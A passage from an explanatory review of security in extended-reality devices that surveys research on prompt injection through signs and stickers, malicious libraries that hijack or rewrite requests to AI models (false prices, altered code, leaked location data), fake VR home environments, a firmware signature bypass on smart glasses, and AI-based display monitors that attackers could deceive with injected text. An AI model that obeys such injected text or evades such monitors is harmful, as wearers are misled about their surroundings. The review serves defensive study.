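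These were single demonstrations, so they do not show how often such errors happen. The instruction in the road scene was a virtual object, so the attacker would need an app that can draw in the headset. A stranger with a printed sign has less control, because the sign comes into view when the wearer turns towards it.

Even so, the results weaken the case for relying on the wearer. Someone who gets a wrong answer because of text outside their view has no reason to suspect that text. A wearer may also see a warning that the assistant misses, and assume that the assistant has taken it into account. If the glasses have no display, the wearer cannot see which picture the app sent.

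Xiu suggests cropping the picture to roughly what the wearer can see, or blurring or labelling the rest. Cropping would remove some text that the wearer can't see, but it could also remove a real hazard at the edge. Xiu would accept losing some content that the wearer can see, because unseen content can affect an answer without the wearer knowing. A preview before the app sends the picture would make the boundary clear, but checking a preview for every question would be tiresome. Xiu did not test any of these measures.

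A blind wearer also cannot use a preview. The assistant could instead say which text it used, for example that its directions come from a paper notice beside the door. The robot experiment suggests that this is feasible, because the models nearly always mentioned the note when they followed it. But the wrong directions that Li and colleagues counted as successful attacks did not mention their source, so the app would have to ask the model for its sources and check that the list is complete.

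## Malicious software inside the headset or the application

Malicious code inside an app can interfere with every question the wearer asks, wherever they are, whereas a printed notice can mislead the assistant only while the camera films it. An attacker can put the code there without breaking into the device, because developers build XR apps largely from components that other people wrote.

### Why a library can reach the whole scene

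Most developers build XR apps in a game engine such as Unity, which handles drawing, movement and input. They add features, from 3D models to camera access, by downloading libraries from Unity's stores or from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The libraries and the developer's own code end up in one program with one scene.

Web pages also mix code from different companies, but browsers can keep it separate. If a shop's page shows an advertisement in a separate frame, the browser stops the advertiser's code from reading what the customer types into the shop's form. Engines such as Unity let code from different companies share far more, so the library in Zhang and colleagues' threat model can change virtual objects, call public functions and listen for public events. These events are notices that one part of a program broadcasts so that other parts can respond. For instance, an app might broadcast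 an event when the user starts a question so that a microphone icon lights up, and a hostile library would receive the same notice.

Permissions don't solve this, because the operating system grants them to the app as a whole. Android works this way, and Meta's Quest headsets run a modified version of it. If a visitor lets a museum-guide app use the camera to identify paintings, a library that only animates the app's menus can use the camera too. The risk grows with the number of libraries. If, for illustration, each of an app's 20 libraries independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

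### Four attacks on AI assistants

Zhang and colleagues built working attacks on four systems, three of them with a hostile library.

Researchers attacked QuestCameraKit, a set of templates for apps that send camera images to a model, on a Meta Quest 3 using GPT-4o. The malicious library detected when the user started a question and sent the model a second request. The app did not check that an answer belonged to the user's question, so it played the second answer over the genuine one. Users heard an irrelevant story, a meaningless reply or the wrong direction to a door. When the library requested a dangerous instruction, GPT-4o refused, but the refusal still replaced the answer the user wanted. The paper describes QuestCameraKit as Meta's, but its reference list credits an individual developer, so the weakness may not be in Meta's own code.

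The menus in Google's XR-Objects show details of real products, such as price and calories. The app gets these details by sending Gemini 2.0 Flash a screenshot that includes virtual content instead of the plain camera image. In one attack, a malicious library added text so faint that a user could easily overlook it, but the model processed it along with the product. The menu then priced a drink at $9,999. In other examples, the menu gave a false name or calorie count, hid allergy information, presented a product as safe even if it had expired, or showed no details at all. A company could use such an attack to make a rival's drink look expensive or fattening. The attack worked because the app treated the screenshot as a picture of the product, even though any library could draw on it.

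Microsoft's LLMR, used here on a HoloLens 2 headset, lets people create virtual objects by describing them. One language model plans, another describes the existing scene, another writes the code, and an inspector model helps correct the code if the software reports errors. The hostile library could edit the text sent to the code-writing model. A user who asked for a sphere got a cube, a sphere hidden by a larger cube, or an invisible block that prevented them from touching anything. Other edits deleted the rest of the scene, imitated the user's input, or made the new code record the user's location and motion readings. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attacker could then pass these records to other people in a shared session.

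The inspector stopped none of these attacks. It is meant to fix errors, and malicious code can run without any. A library with so much access could do some of this damage without the model, but with the model, the attacker doesn't have to design each attack for a particular scene. Using the model may also reduce the amount of suspicious code in the library that a reviewer could find.

The fourth attack, on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, changed only the physical scene, with stickers on products and messages on screens, and used no library. A sticker on a packet of biscuits made the assistant name a different brand and give about 200 calories instead of 170. A message on a screen made it announce a discount at a cosmetics chain instead of describing the screen. The model failed in the same way as the models tested with printed signs.

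Two other tests on the glasses involved no attacker. The assistant explained how to wash a pile of dishes without mentioning the mobile phone among them. It also gave a heating time for a bowl in a microwave, though there was a metal spoon inside and no food. GPT-4o on the Quest also missed the phone, but it advised removing metal objects from the microwave. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the glasses did worse because they used one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's glasses have since moved to Muse Spark, so the results may not apply to the current assistant.

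The four demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but they are selected examples with no success rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the false price appeared every time or once in ten attempts. None of the tests measured whether people believed the answers.

### GPT-5 as a check on generated code

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether another model could catch the attacks on LLMR. They gave GPT-5 the 14 malicious instructions and, separately, the code that resulted from each. In each request, they listed five kinds of attack and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the material contained any of them.

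| What GPT-5 examined | Cases caught |
|---|---|
| The instruction | 4 of 14 |
| The code | 4 of 14 |
| Either of the two | 6 of 14 |

Two cases therefore turned up in both checks, and eight in neither. GPT-5 did particularly badly on code that altered the user's behaviour or leaked data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of XR examples in its training data.

The code may also be ambiguous, because whether it is malicious depends on what the user asked for. Games use invisible blocks to keep players inside the playing area, and developers print the frame rate to find out why an app is slow. A checker might do better if it compared the code with the user's original request, because it could then flag code that deletes everything else when the user asked only for a sphere. The app would have to store that request where libraries could not edit it.

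The sample of 14 attacks is too small for a precise estimate. If it were random, a detection rate of 6 in 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 67%. But the researchers wrote all the attacks themselves, for one system. The trial also gives no rate of false alarms on harmless code, so it doesn't show whether the checker can tell attacks from harmless code.

Models have become much stronger since GPT-5, so a current one could well catch more. A new trial should include ordinary code as well as attacks, and let the attacker revise any instruction the checker catches.

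### Limiting what a library can reach

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to avoid public events and objects where possible when they connect a model to an XR app. Private events would have hidden the signal that the Quest attack relied on, and a private text field would have made the instructions in LLMR harder to change. Avoiding public events does make it less convenient to combine components from different sources. Also, in most programming languages, marking something as private mainly helps programmers avoid mistakes and is a weak barrier against hostile code in the same program.

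They also advise keeping system prompts secret, labeling or masking virtual text before a model processes the picture, and using the strongest model available. The evidence for secrecy is weak. They found it harder to devise attacks for the Quest kit, which had a private system prompt, than for XR-Objects, which had a public one. But the two systems also used different models and the attacks worked differently, so the prompt may not explain the difference.

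Running a library as a separate program with its own memory and permissions would provide a firmer barrier. The menu library in the museum guide would then receive the text of the menu but never the camera image. Separation is difficult because any exchange between programs has to fit into the roughly 11 milliseconds available for each frame. It would therefore be easier for code that handles payments, usage statistics or questions to a model than for code that animates the scene.

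Headset makers can also withhold sensitive data from every app. This keeps the data from a hostile library but rules out useful apps. Eight of the 23 developers interviewed by Cai and colleagues complained that existing privacy measures, such as blocking access to the camera, restrict what they can create. A separate permission for each library would be a compromise, but users already tire of permission requests and could not easily judge a library they had never heard of. Developers are better placed to make that choice. The next section covers another form of isolation, limits on what an app may draw.

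### A false layer around the VR session

An attacker can also imitate the whole system instead of interfering with one app. In *Inception Attacks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a malicious app that copies a headset's home environment and the apps in it. Victims think they are opening a browser or joining a friend in a virtual world, but they never leave the attacker's app. The app can record passwords, change a payment, or alter what two people hear each other say, while passing everything else on to the real service.

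Computers and phones have defences against fake windows, which are an old trick. Browsers display the site's address, and Android prevents apps from covering its status bar. Researchers have also proposed showing a secret picture, known only to the owner, beside genuine screens. VR systems usually omit such signs because they interrupt the experience, so users cannot check which app is producing their surroundings. VR resists older attacks that lay a false button over a real one, because it displays only one 3D environment at a time. Yang and colleagues got around this by replacing the entire environment.

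The attacker needs no physical access to the headset and no administrator rights, but the headset must be in developer mode, which lets people install apps from outside the official store and control the device from a computer. Many ordinary owners turn on this mode for extra features, and some companies need it to manage their headsets. The victim must also either approve a connection from a computer on the same wireless network or install an app that looks useful and grant it similar access. Once the attacker's software is in place, it waits until the user leaves an app, when a brief change of scene is normal, and then opens the false home.

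Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 27 people, who thought they were rating VR apps on a Quest Pro. Each person filled in a form in the real browser and later another in the fake one, where all 27 entered their institutional ID. One participant, who used VR every day, voiced suspicion before the researchers explained the attack. That person continued anyway, but would probably have investigated outside a study. After the explanation, 14 recalled some difference between the two parts of the study.

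| Experience with VR | Participants | Recalled a difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 3 | 2 |
| Weekly use | 6 | 5 |
| Several previous uses | 10 | 5 |
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 14 |

Regular users were about twice as likely as other participants to recall something odd (7 of 9, compared with 7 of 18). But the regular users had attributed the differences, such as a cursor of the wrong size, to the glitches and updates they were used to. The remaining 13 participants remembered nothing unusual.

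The laboratory probably made the deception easier. Participants used an unfamiliar headset from the researchers and had no reason to expect theft from the people running the study. Someone at home might notice a missing app or a changed background. But these participants had seen the headset's real home environment only minutes earlier, which should have helped them compare the two.

A second study tested whether the person on the other end of a hijacked conversation would notice. Twelve participants met an interviewer in VRChat, a social VR app, and answered four questions. The attacker passed on the interviewer's live voice for the first two questions and played recordings for the other two. Two of the four participants who spoke to the interviewer every day became suspicious, but none of the eight who knew the interviewer less well did. One of the two had asked for a clarification and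 got no reply, and the other found a recording too generic. A cloned voice that could answer follow-up questions would remove the first clue.

Switching off developer mode closes the main route into the headset. An attacker could still hide a copied home environment in an app from the official store and open it when the user pressed a false exit button inside the app. But such an app could not intercept the controller's home button, which would always return the user to the real system. A button that no app can override is therefore a valuable defence, provided that users press it instead of the app's own exit button. Yang and colleagues reported the attack to Meta, which acknowledged it.

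### Running unapproved code on Meta's glasses

Smart glasses depend on a phone, which an attacker might control. In *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses*, the security researcher pamoutaf (2026) describes how she ran her own software on a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. To let outside developers' phone apps use the glasses, the phone downloads a component from Meta and installs it on the glasses. Up to firmware version 126, nothing verified that the component came from Meta, so she was able to replace it with her own.

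The glasses have no screen, so she made them beep to confirm that her code was running. She could then send them commands from the phone. She lost access after about five days, perhaps because Meta had noticed and fixed the flaw. She reported her findings to Meta and accepted a payment.

Version 127 added a check of the component's digital signature, which should prove who made it. *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code* (Arntz, 2026) reports that she bypassed this check as well. A settings file from the phone turned the check on or off, and the glasses verified only the file's format, not its authenticity. Anyone who controlled the phone could therefore turn off the check meant to protect the glasses from software sent by the phone. Signing the settings file, or making the check permanent in the firmware, would remove that weakness.

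Both methods required control of the phone paired with the glasses, so a stranger in the street could not have used them. A more plausible attacker is someone who sets up the glasses for another person, such as a controlling partner. The code also ran with only an app's limited rights. The researcher was still looking for a way to gain wider rights when her first access ended, and she did not demonstrate theft of recordings or camera images. Arntz reports no fix for the bypass and advises owners to keep the firmware and phone app up to date.

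Cheaper glasses may be easier targets, and Arntz describes some of them as a security disaster. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch Privacy Watchdog Tells Consumers Not to Buy AI Smart Glasses*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority examined six types of AI camera glasses and found that strangers nearby could connect to them. Faisal does not specify how many of the six had this flaw or what a stranger could do once connected. Such an attack would need neither the owner's phone nor a hostile library, so it would bypass defences against attacks through either. The authority advised consumers not to buy AI glasses.

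### What XR developers know about these risks

Developers decide which libraries go into an app, and Cai and colleagues' 23 interviews give some idea of how carefully they choose. The study appeared in 2025 and again in February 2026 at NDSS, a security conference. Both versions report the same interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The researchers contacted 412 qualified developers, of whom 34 signed up and 23 took part. All had published at least one XR project, and two had contributed to apps with more than a million downloads. People with some interest in security were probably more willing to discuss it for 90 minutes, so other developers may know even less about it.

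Thirteen of the 23 participants said that XR developers tend to rely blindly on other people's packages, judging by their own work or that of colleagues. One said that people constantly use ready-made functions without knowing what is inside them. Small teams have good reason to use such packages, since writing their own networking or avatar software would take months. Participants also complained that some suppliers reveal too little about how their components work.

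Cai and colleagues then presented their seven categories of attack, which range from shoulder surfing to physical discomfort. On average, the developers had never heard of 3.7 of them. They rated how practical the attacks were from 1 to 7, with a median of 6. The median was 7 for attacks they already knew about and 5 for those new to them. These ratings are opinions that the presentation may have raised, and they are weak evidence of how easily an attack would work on a current headset.

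Five developers thought that attacks such as false inputs and manipulation of perception were technically difficult. Eight saw little reason for anyone to carry out attacks that mainly spoil the user's experience, because they seemed unprofitable. The false prices in XR-Objects are a counterexample, because a competitor could profit from them directly.

The developers also disagreed about who should deal with the threats. Five gave physical discomfort a lower priority because users can take off the headset or close their eyes. Three said headset makers and governments were responsible for hardware leaks. Others said protecting users was the development team's job. Cai and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility and argue that developers should do more, even about hardware threats.

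That seems too demanding for a two-person studio that cannot change the headset. It is fairer for libraries, which the studio chooses. Taking off the headset also does not stop most of the attacks in this section. It ends the dizziness, but the hostile library stays in the app, and a victim of the false home environment still does not learn that it was false.

App stores could catch some of what developers miss. Of the fourteen participants who had published on Meta's Quest platforms, four said their apps had not undergone a detailed security and privacy review. Of the six who had published on Apple's platform, four considered its policies adequate. Four participants said that other channels, including SideQuest, had hardly any security and privacy requirements. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish a disguised app on SideQuest.

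Better tools would help only if developers used them, and 14 of the 23 developers were unfamiliar with programs that search code for vulnerabilities. The same number did not know about existing protections in the operating system or game engine. Cai and colleagues recommend building security warnings into the software developers use to write code, so that reminders appear while they work on the relevant feature. Earlier research on mobile apps suggests that such reminders encourage safer designs, but Cai and colleagues did not test them with XR developers.

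## Misleading virtual content and monitoring of the display

Hostile code that can draw in the wearer's view can mislead the wearer without disturbing the sensors or the AI model, for example by drawing a false arrow on the floor. Researchers have studied two main defences. One is a monitor, a separate program that checks whether virtual content in the finished picture has changed what the scene means. The other is a set of operating system rules that limit where apps may draw.

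### Seven ways to change what a scene means

*Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) sorts these attacks by format and purpose. The format is the kind of content the attacker changes, either a character, a phrase or a pattern such as a symbol or an arrow. The purpose is to replace real information, obscure it or add false information. The table gives the paper's example of each combination.

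| Format | Replace | Obscure | Add false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Exit 3 becomes exit 8 | – | – |
| Phrase | "Traces of nuts" becomes "traces of milk" | A white disc covers the number on a speed limit sign | A text box invites drivers to park beside a no-parking sign |
| Pattern | The arrow on a one-way sign points the other way | Virtual content hides an electricity warning symbol | A U-turn sign appears at the roadside |

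Two cells are empty because an attacker can hardly hide a character without affecting the whole word, and a single added character rarely means anything.

Xiu and Gorlatova also define the purposes mathematically. If R is the set of meaningful items in the real scene and A the set in the augmented view, then:

- **Replace:** A and R have the same number of items, but at least one item has a different meaning.
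- **Obscure:** A ⊂ R, so something is missing.
- **Add:** R ⊂ A, and at least one new item contradicts the real scene.

Real attacks can fit none of these three definitions. For example, if an attacker covers two warnings and adds one false label, the sets differ in size and neither contains the other.

### How people react to false content

*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested how false content affects people. Its 21 participants, aged 20 to 28, wore a Quest 2 headset with an extra camera that showed them the real room. They thought the study was about how wearing a headset affects simple tasks.

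In the first task, participants watched a red box on a real monitor and had to click as soon as it turned green. When the software laid a virtual green box over the real red one, 15 of the 21 participants clicked. Nobody had clicked too early in the previous round, which had no virtual content. Six clicked even when the virtual box was red and gave no false information, so surprise probably caused some of the errors.

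The virtual boxes were partly transparent and slightly out of place, and participants could still see the real colour. Xiu and Gorlatova count clearly misaligned content as harmless. That seems reasonable for someone studying a sign, but less so for someone who has to react in under a second.

The attacks also had after-effects. In the attack round, participants were unusually slow on 39% of the clicks that involved no virtual content, compared with 6% in the round before. The attack round always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

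In the second task, participants memorised a sequence of flashing buttons. When the headset played phone sounds during one of the harder levels, 12 people failed that level, compared with 2 in the round without sounds.

In the third, participants counted red cards among virtual playing cards while a message on the real monitor told them to raise a hand. The message grew larger and finally flashed, but 13 of the 21 reacted only after the cards had gone. The researchers had told 16 participants to stay aware of their surroundings, and 10 of them still reacted late. The cards, which contained nothing false, worked by taking up attention, and none of the seven types covers that.

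In interviews, 14 of 20 participants said they first thought the false content was a glitch, much as Sajid and colleagues' participants blamed their equipment. Others thought it was there to help them. Ten guessed it was a deliberate part of the study, but suspicion did not reliably protect them. One person noticed that a virtual green box had appeared with the real one, decided to click whenever a virtual box appeared, and then clicked on a red one.

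The study did not include harmless virtual content for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of deception from that of distraction. The participants were also few, young and mostly from the technology industry.

Cheng and colleagues recommend a control that reliably removes all virtual content at once, so that the wearer can check what is real. It would be easy to implement and would work against all seven types. But people would use it only if they suspected manipulation, and most of the study's participants suspected a glitch instead.

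### Checking the composed view

A monitor checks the display for misleading content whether or not the wearer suspects anything. It captures the composed view of the real scene and the virtual content. Most designs also capture the plain camera image and compare it with the composed view to identify the virtual content. The software then extracts text and objects, and a model assesses whether the virtual content changes the meaning of the scene. If it does, the system warns the wearer or fades the content.

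Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova (2025), in *ViDDAR*, built one check for content that blocks the view and another for content that misleads. In the first, a VLM names the object in the camera image that most needs attention, such as a stop sign. Smaller models then find and outline that object in each new image. The system reacts when virtual content covers at least a quarter of it:

|K ∩ V| ≥ 0.25 × |K|

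K is the set of pixels that belong to the object, and V is the set that belongs to virtual content. If the condition holds, the device makes the virtual content more transparent.

This check, which measures the overlap between virtual content and the object, was right on 92.15% of 306 image pairs and took 533 milliseconds on a phone connected to a nearby server. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 81.04% when it was simply asked whether virtual content blocked the object.

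The delay would be longer for a new hazard, because the VLM had already named the object before the timing began. The researchers also chose the limit of one quarter after examining the same image pairs, which may make the result look better than it is. That limit is also generous for a sign, since a much smaller patch could hide its number.

The second check looks for misleading virtual content, such as a virtual plant on a smart speaker that might lead someone to water the speaker. GPT-4o judges whether the plant is well aligned, looks realistic and gives a wrong idea of the speaker. The system warns the wearer only if all three answers are yes. Accuracy was 82.46% on 114 image pairs, and an answer took 9.62 seconds. About one alarm in four was false, and the check missed about one attack in six. It also runs only when the wearer requests it, so a wearer who suspects nothing is again unprotected.

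### VIM-Sense and the value of step-by-step questions

Xiu and Gorlatova's own monitor, VIM-Sense, also compares the text in the two images. Text-recognition software extracts the text from both, and the system sends it to a VLM along with the images. The VLM describes the real scene and then the virtual content, assesses whether the content changes any information, and answers yes or no.

The evaluation of VIM-Sense used 452 pairs of short videos, 241 with attacks and 211 without. About two thirds of the pairs came from a phone pointed at pictures on a large monitor, and the rest came from a Quest 3 in real places. The table compares VIM-Sense with simpler versions.

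| Method | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text only (text attacks) | 64.02% | 1.05 s |
| GPT-4o with one short question | 62.83% | 3.35 s |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step questions | 86.95% | 6.96 s |
| VIM-Sense with GPT-4o | 88.94% | 7.07 s |

Most of the gain came from the step-by-step questions, which roughly doubled the delay. Reading the text added only two percentage points and about a tenth of a second. VIM-Sense did best on replaced phrases, at 95.16%, and worst on added patterns, at 77.42%.

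In 30 trials with a phone app, the delay averaged 7.17 seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about ten metres in that time, far enough to take a wrong turning. Xiu and Gorlatova consider the delay acceptable for indoor navigation, where content changes slowly, but not for driving.

VIM-Sense's accuracy depended heavily on how the request to the model described the user. With the standard request, which described the user as not easily fooled, VIM-Sense missed 26 attacks and raised 24 false alarms. When the request described the user as easily fooled, it missed only 13 attacks but raised 125 false alarms, on 59% of the harmless videos. Someone therefore has to judge how easily the user is fooled, which varies with the person and the task.

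### Eleven models and contradictory signs

VIM-Sense and ViDDAR need the plain camera image as well as the composed view. ContrAR, the benchmark by Xiu and colleagues introduced earlier, tests how well detectors work with the composed view alone. Published in April 2026, it contains 312 videos recorded with a Quest 3, half of which have virtual content that contradicts itself. One video shows written directions to a restroom on the right and an arrow pointing left. Another shows a written biohazard warning beside a symbol for high voltage.

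The videos cover indoor navigation (54), outdoor navigation (60), safety inspection (42), a smart apartment (90) and shopping (66). Ten people watched all of them, and their average agreement with the labels was 4.66 out of 5. They knew what to look for, so their agreement confirms the labels but does not show that the contradictions would mislead anyone in practice.

The researchers tested 11 models with either the middle frame of each video or the first, middle and last frames. Guessing would score 50%.

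| Model | One frame | Delay | Three frames | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.14% | 19.29 s | 85.58% | 23.78 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.05% | 11.47 s | 86.54% | 16.61 s |
| GPT-4o | 79.17% | 5.92 s | 84.62% | 7.26 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.97% | 14.29 s | 76.60% | 15.56 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.81% | 9.90 s | 71.47% | 10.58 s |
| Grok 4 | 68.27% | 27.76 s | 64.74% | 49.09 s |
| Grok 2 Vision | 64.74% | 4.66 s | 66.03% | 6.28 s |
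| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.78% | 16.55 s | 68.59% | 18.01 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.85% | 7.14 s | 58.01% | 8.46 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.26% | 13.51 s | 64.10% | 14.93 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.01% | 4.14 s | 58.97% | 4.29 s |

GPT-5 was the most accurate detector, but its results came after the 5- to 15-second clips had ended. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the fastest but little more accurate than guessing. GPT-4o with three frames was a fair compromise between speed and accuracy, but its third frame comes from the end of the clip, so a live system would have to take its frames from a shorter period.

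Providing more frames improved performance for some models but reduced it for others. GPT-4o scored only 56.41% when given just the words in the frame, because many contradictions involve an arrow or a symbol.

GPT-5's errors included overlooking a virtual sun icon, misinterpreting an arrow that led to a broken lift, and treating an expired discount as a contradiction. The task itself has a bigger limitation, because ContrAR counts a scene as harmless if a hostile app draws a single false arrow and nothing virtual contradicts it. The detector also cannot identify which app drew each item, so it can warn the wearer but cannot determine which app to block.

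### Newer and faster methods

As of December 2026, all 11 models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably be more accurate. It is less clear whether they would be faster, because longer reasoning often improves a model's answers but takes more time.

Another approach is to track the scene over time. CADAR, the system presented in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev et al., 2025), uses a VLM to turn each video frame into a graph of objects and their relations, then compares each object with earlier sightings of it. It raises an alarm if the object's description or appearance has changed more than normal variation would explain, the same principle as the sensor alarms described earlier. It also reports an attack if an important object is missing from two frames in a row or a new object seems implausible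 in its surroundings.

CADAR scored 80.1% on an extended version of the VIM-Sense videos, compared with 69.4% for the next best method. A person can also see which object caused the alarm. But a headset would need to combine the rule for missing objects with data on the wearer's pose, because an exit sign also disappears when the wearer turns away from it. *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Imani and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar graph to score how far virtual content distorts perception.

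Industry is also interested in monitoring the display. AWE's *Toward Evaluating and Securing XR Experiences in Real Time* (2026), the announcement of a talk at the June 2026 AWE conference, describes a near-real-time monitor that can trigger corrections and also checks whether spatial sound contradicts the picture. The announcement lists low delay as a central challenge but gives no figures.

If the monitor can't be made faster, the system could hold back new content until the monitor has checked it. The wearer would then see a late label instead of a false one. The delay might be acceptable for a product description, but not for a collision warning.

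### Why most alarms would be false

Half the videos in ContrAR contain an attack, but in daily life attacks should be rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 view in 1,000 is an attack and that the detector is right 88% of the time on attacks and harmless views alike. The share of alarms that are real is:

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If 0.1% of views contain an attack, 100 out of every 100,000 do. A detector that catches 88% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 12% of harmless views would catch 88 of those attacks and raise 11,988 false alarms on the other 99,900 views. Only 88 of its 12,076 alarms, or about 0.7%, would be real.

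The equal error rates are an assumption, because ContrAR does not report GPT-5's missed attacks and false alarms separately. VIM-Sense's results, which separate the two types of error, give about 0.8%.

With one check every ten seconds, the wearer would get about 43 false alarms an hour and would soon switch the monitor off. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise false alarms on only about 1 in 1,100 harmless views. ContrAR is too small to show that any model achieves this rate, because even a model with no false alarms on its 156 harmless videos could actually raise them on almost 2% of harmless views.

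Even with a second detector, most alarms would still be false. If two detectors with these error rates made mistakes independently and the system warned only when both agreed, about 5% of alarms would be real. In practice, the share would probably be lower because the same scenes would tend to mislead both detectors.

It would help more to check the display only where a mistake could be dangerous, such as when new content appears near a staircase or a road. The response can also be mild. Fading a shop's label for a few seconds does little harm if the alarm is false, but removing a genuine arrow to a fire exit could do more harm than many attacks.

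### Rules for what apps may draw

An operating system can prevent some attacks without judging what virtual content means. *Securing Augmented Reality Output* (Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues, 2017) presents Arya, an experimental AR platform that applies rules to every virtual object before displaying it. Each rule has a condition and an action. For example, Arya makes an object transparent if it covers a pedestrian or a road sign. Other rules keep exit signs visible, limit how fast objects can move, hide text messages while a car is moving and stop apps from covering each other's content.

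A rule's actions can only make an object less intrusive, by shrinking, slowing, fading or removing it. This keeps rules from conflicting. For example, if one rule allows an opacity of at most 50% and another at most 30%, then 30% satisfies both. A badly written rule can therefore never make an app more intrusive, but it can hide too much, which is dangerous if it hides a genuine warning.

Arya checks rules about the real scene in every frame, because a pedestrian can walk behind a virtual object that has not moved. It notifies an app that its object must be more transparent without giving the reason, which could reveal that someone is behind the object.

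With 48 virtual objects and seven active rules, Arya's frame rate hardly changed. With 500 objects, the most demanding rule, which prohibits covering other apps' content, reduced it from 51 to 32 frames a second. However, Lebeck and colleagues tested Arya in simulated scenes where the software knew the position of every person and sign. On a real device, the system would first have to recognise them. ViDDAR's first check, which is similar to an Arya rule with real recognition, took about half a second.

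The taxonomy shows which attacks such rules can stop. An attacker has to cover something to replace or obscure real information, so a rule against covering road signs would stop exit 3 from becoming exit 8, though it would also block a useful translation of the sign. An attacker can add false information without covering anything. Because Arya controls when and where apps draw but not what they draw, it would allow a false arrow on an empty floor. A monitor that checks the meaning of what apps draw is therefore most useful for added content, although VIM-Sense was weakest on added patterns.

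The rules also constrain a hostile library, but the rule against covering other apps' content does not stop the library from covering its own app's warnings.

### Weaknesses of the monitor

A monitor based on a VLM is open to the same attacks as other VLMs, including injected text aimed at the model. VIM-Sense copies the text it finds in the augmented view into its request, so an attacker's words reach the model both in the picture and as plain text. The main tests of ViDDAR, VIM-Sense and ContrAR used content designed to mislead people. They did not include an attacker who knew about the monitor and tried to deceive it too, so the published accuracy is probably higher than it would be against such an attacker. Arya's rules are harder to manipulate with injected text, but they also depend on recognising people and signs correctly.

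The monitor also needs access to everything the wearer sees, including private messages, bank details and bystanders, whereas an ordinary app may need only part of this. ViDDAR sends both the plain and the augmented images to a server, and VIM-Sense sends pairs of images to a commercial cloud service. In ContrAR's threat model, the detector is an ordinary app with permission to view the whole composed picture, which a malicious app could abuse. Building the monitor into the operating system would avoid granting this permission to an outside developer.

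Running the model on the user's equipment would keep the pictures private, but the small models in these tests were not good enough. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 54.65% in VIM-Sense, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored at most 58.97% on ContrAR. Sending fewer pictures is easier. VIM-Sense compared the two images every half second in its tests and ran the full check only when they differed. A monitor that works this way sends nothing while the wearer's view contains no virtual content, but each picture it sends shows whatever is in front of the wearer.

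## Avatar impersonation and avatar authentication

In a shared virtual space, people recognise each other mainly by their avatars. When Ana's colleagues meet an avatar with her face, they will probably assume that her account is logged in, that the user is showing their own face, that Ana is moving the avatar at that moment, and that a person is behind it. Each of these assumptions can be false while the other three are true.

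| Assumption | How it alone can be false |
|---|---|
| Ana's account is logged in | Ana uses her own avatar on her brother's account |
| The user is showing their own face | Ana logs in as herself but wears a colleague's face |
| Ana is moving the avatar | Ana leaves her headset on a table, still logged in, and a flatmate puts it on |
| A person is behind it | Ana moves the avatar, but an AI agent chooses its words and speaks them in a copy of her voice |

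A login checks only the first assumption, and some headsets barely do that. In the survey by Cayir and colleagues, Microsoft's HoloLens 2 could recognise the wearer's iris, while other devices relied on a PIN or an unlock pattern. The Pico Neo 3 Pro, a headset for businesses, asked for a login only in its app store.

### How a photorealistic avatar works

Many avatar generators handle a person's lasting features separately from their changing ones. According to Wilson and colleagues, one part of the software encodes identity as a long list of numbers, and another encodes expression, gaze and head pose. The identity features can come from a phone scan or, in some recent systems, a single photograph. The changing features come from live sensor data, such as images of the eyes and face from cameras inside the headset.

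Some experimental video-call systems work in a similar way to save bandwidth. Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Puppeteers*, describe how the sender's device transmits one portrait at the start of the call and then only a short code for each video frame. The receiver's device generates the picture:

picture at time t = g(z_t, R)

The generator g produces the picture from a portrait R and a code z_t for the sender's pose and expression at time t. To impersonate someone, an attacker sends the victim's portrait as R and the attacker's own expression codes as z_t, so the victim's face smiles whenever the attacker smiles. Vahdati and colleagues call this puppeteering. It requires no fault in the generator, which works the same way for an honest user.

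Ordinary deepfake detectors do not help, because they detect signs that software made the picture, and in an avatar system software makes every picture. Vahdati and colleagues tested seven of them and measured the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen impostor a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest user. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. None scored above 0.69 on any combination of dataset and generator.

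Pedrouzo-Rodriguez, Delgado-DeRobles and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is It Really You?* that a stolen avatar keeps its owner's appearance and voice, so it is almost impossible for people to detect misuse by sight or sound alone.

### Where an attacker can get a likeness

Wilson and colleagues' threat model lists three places where an attacker could steal the encoded identity features. A malicious app on the user's headset could store the features it receives for drawing the avatar. A compromised server could copy them while relaying them. Another user's device also needs them to draw the avatar, so an attacker who controls that device can collect the features of everyone its owner meets, and the owner may not know.

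Encrypting the features on the network would not protect them in any of these places, because the app, the server or the other device has to decrypt them to use them. An attacker may not even need the features, since any participant can take a screenshot, and a system that builds avatars from one photograph may be able to turn it into a convincing copy. Voices can be copied too, because cloning software needs only a short sample, as *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) explains.

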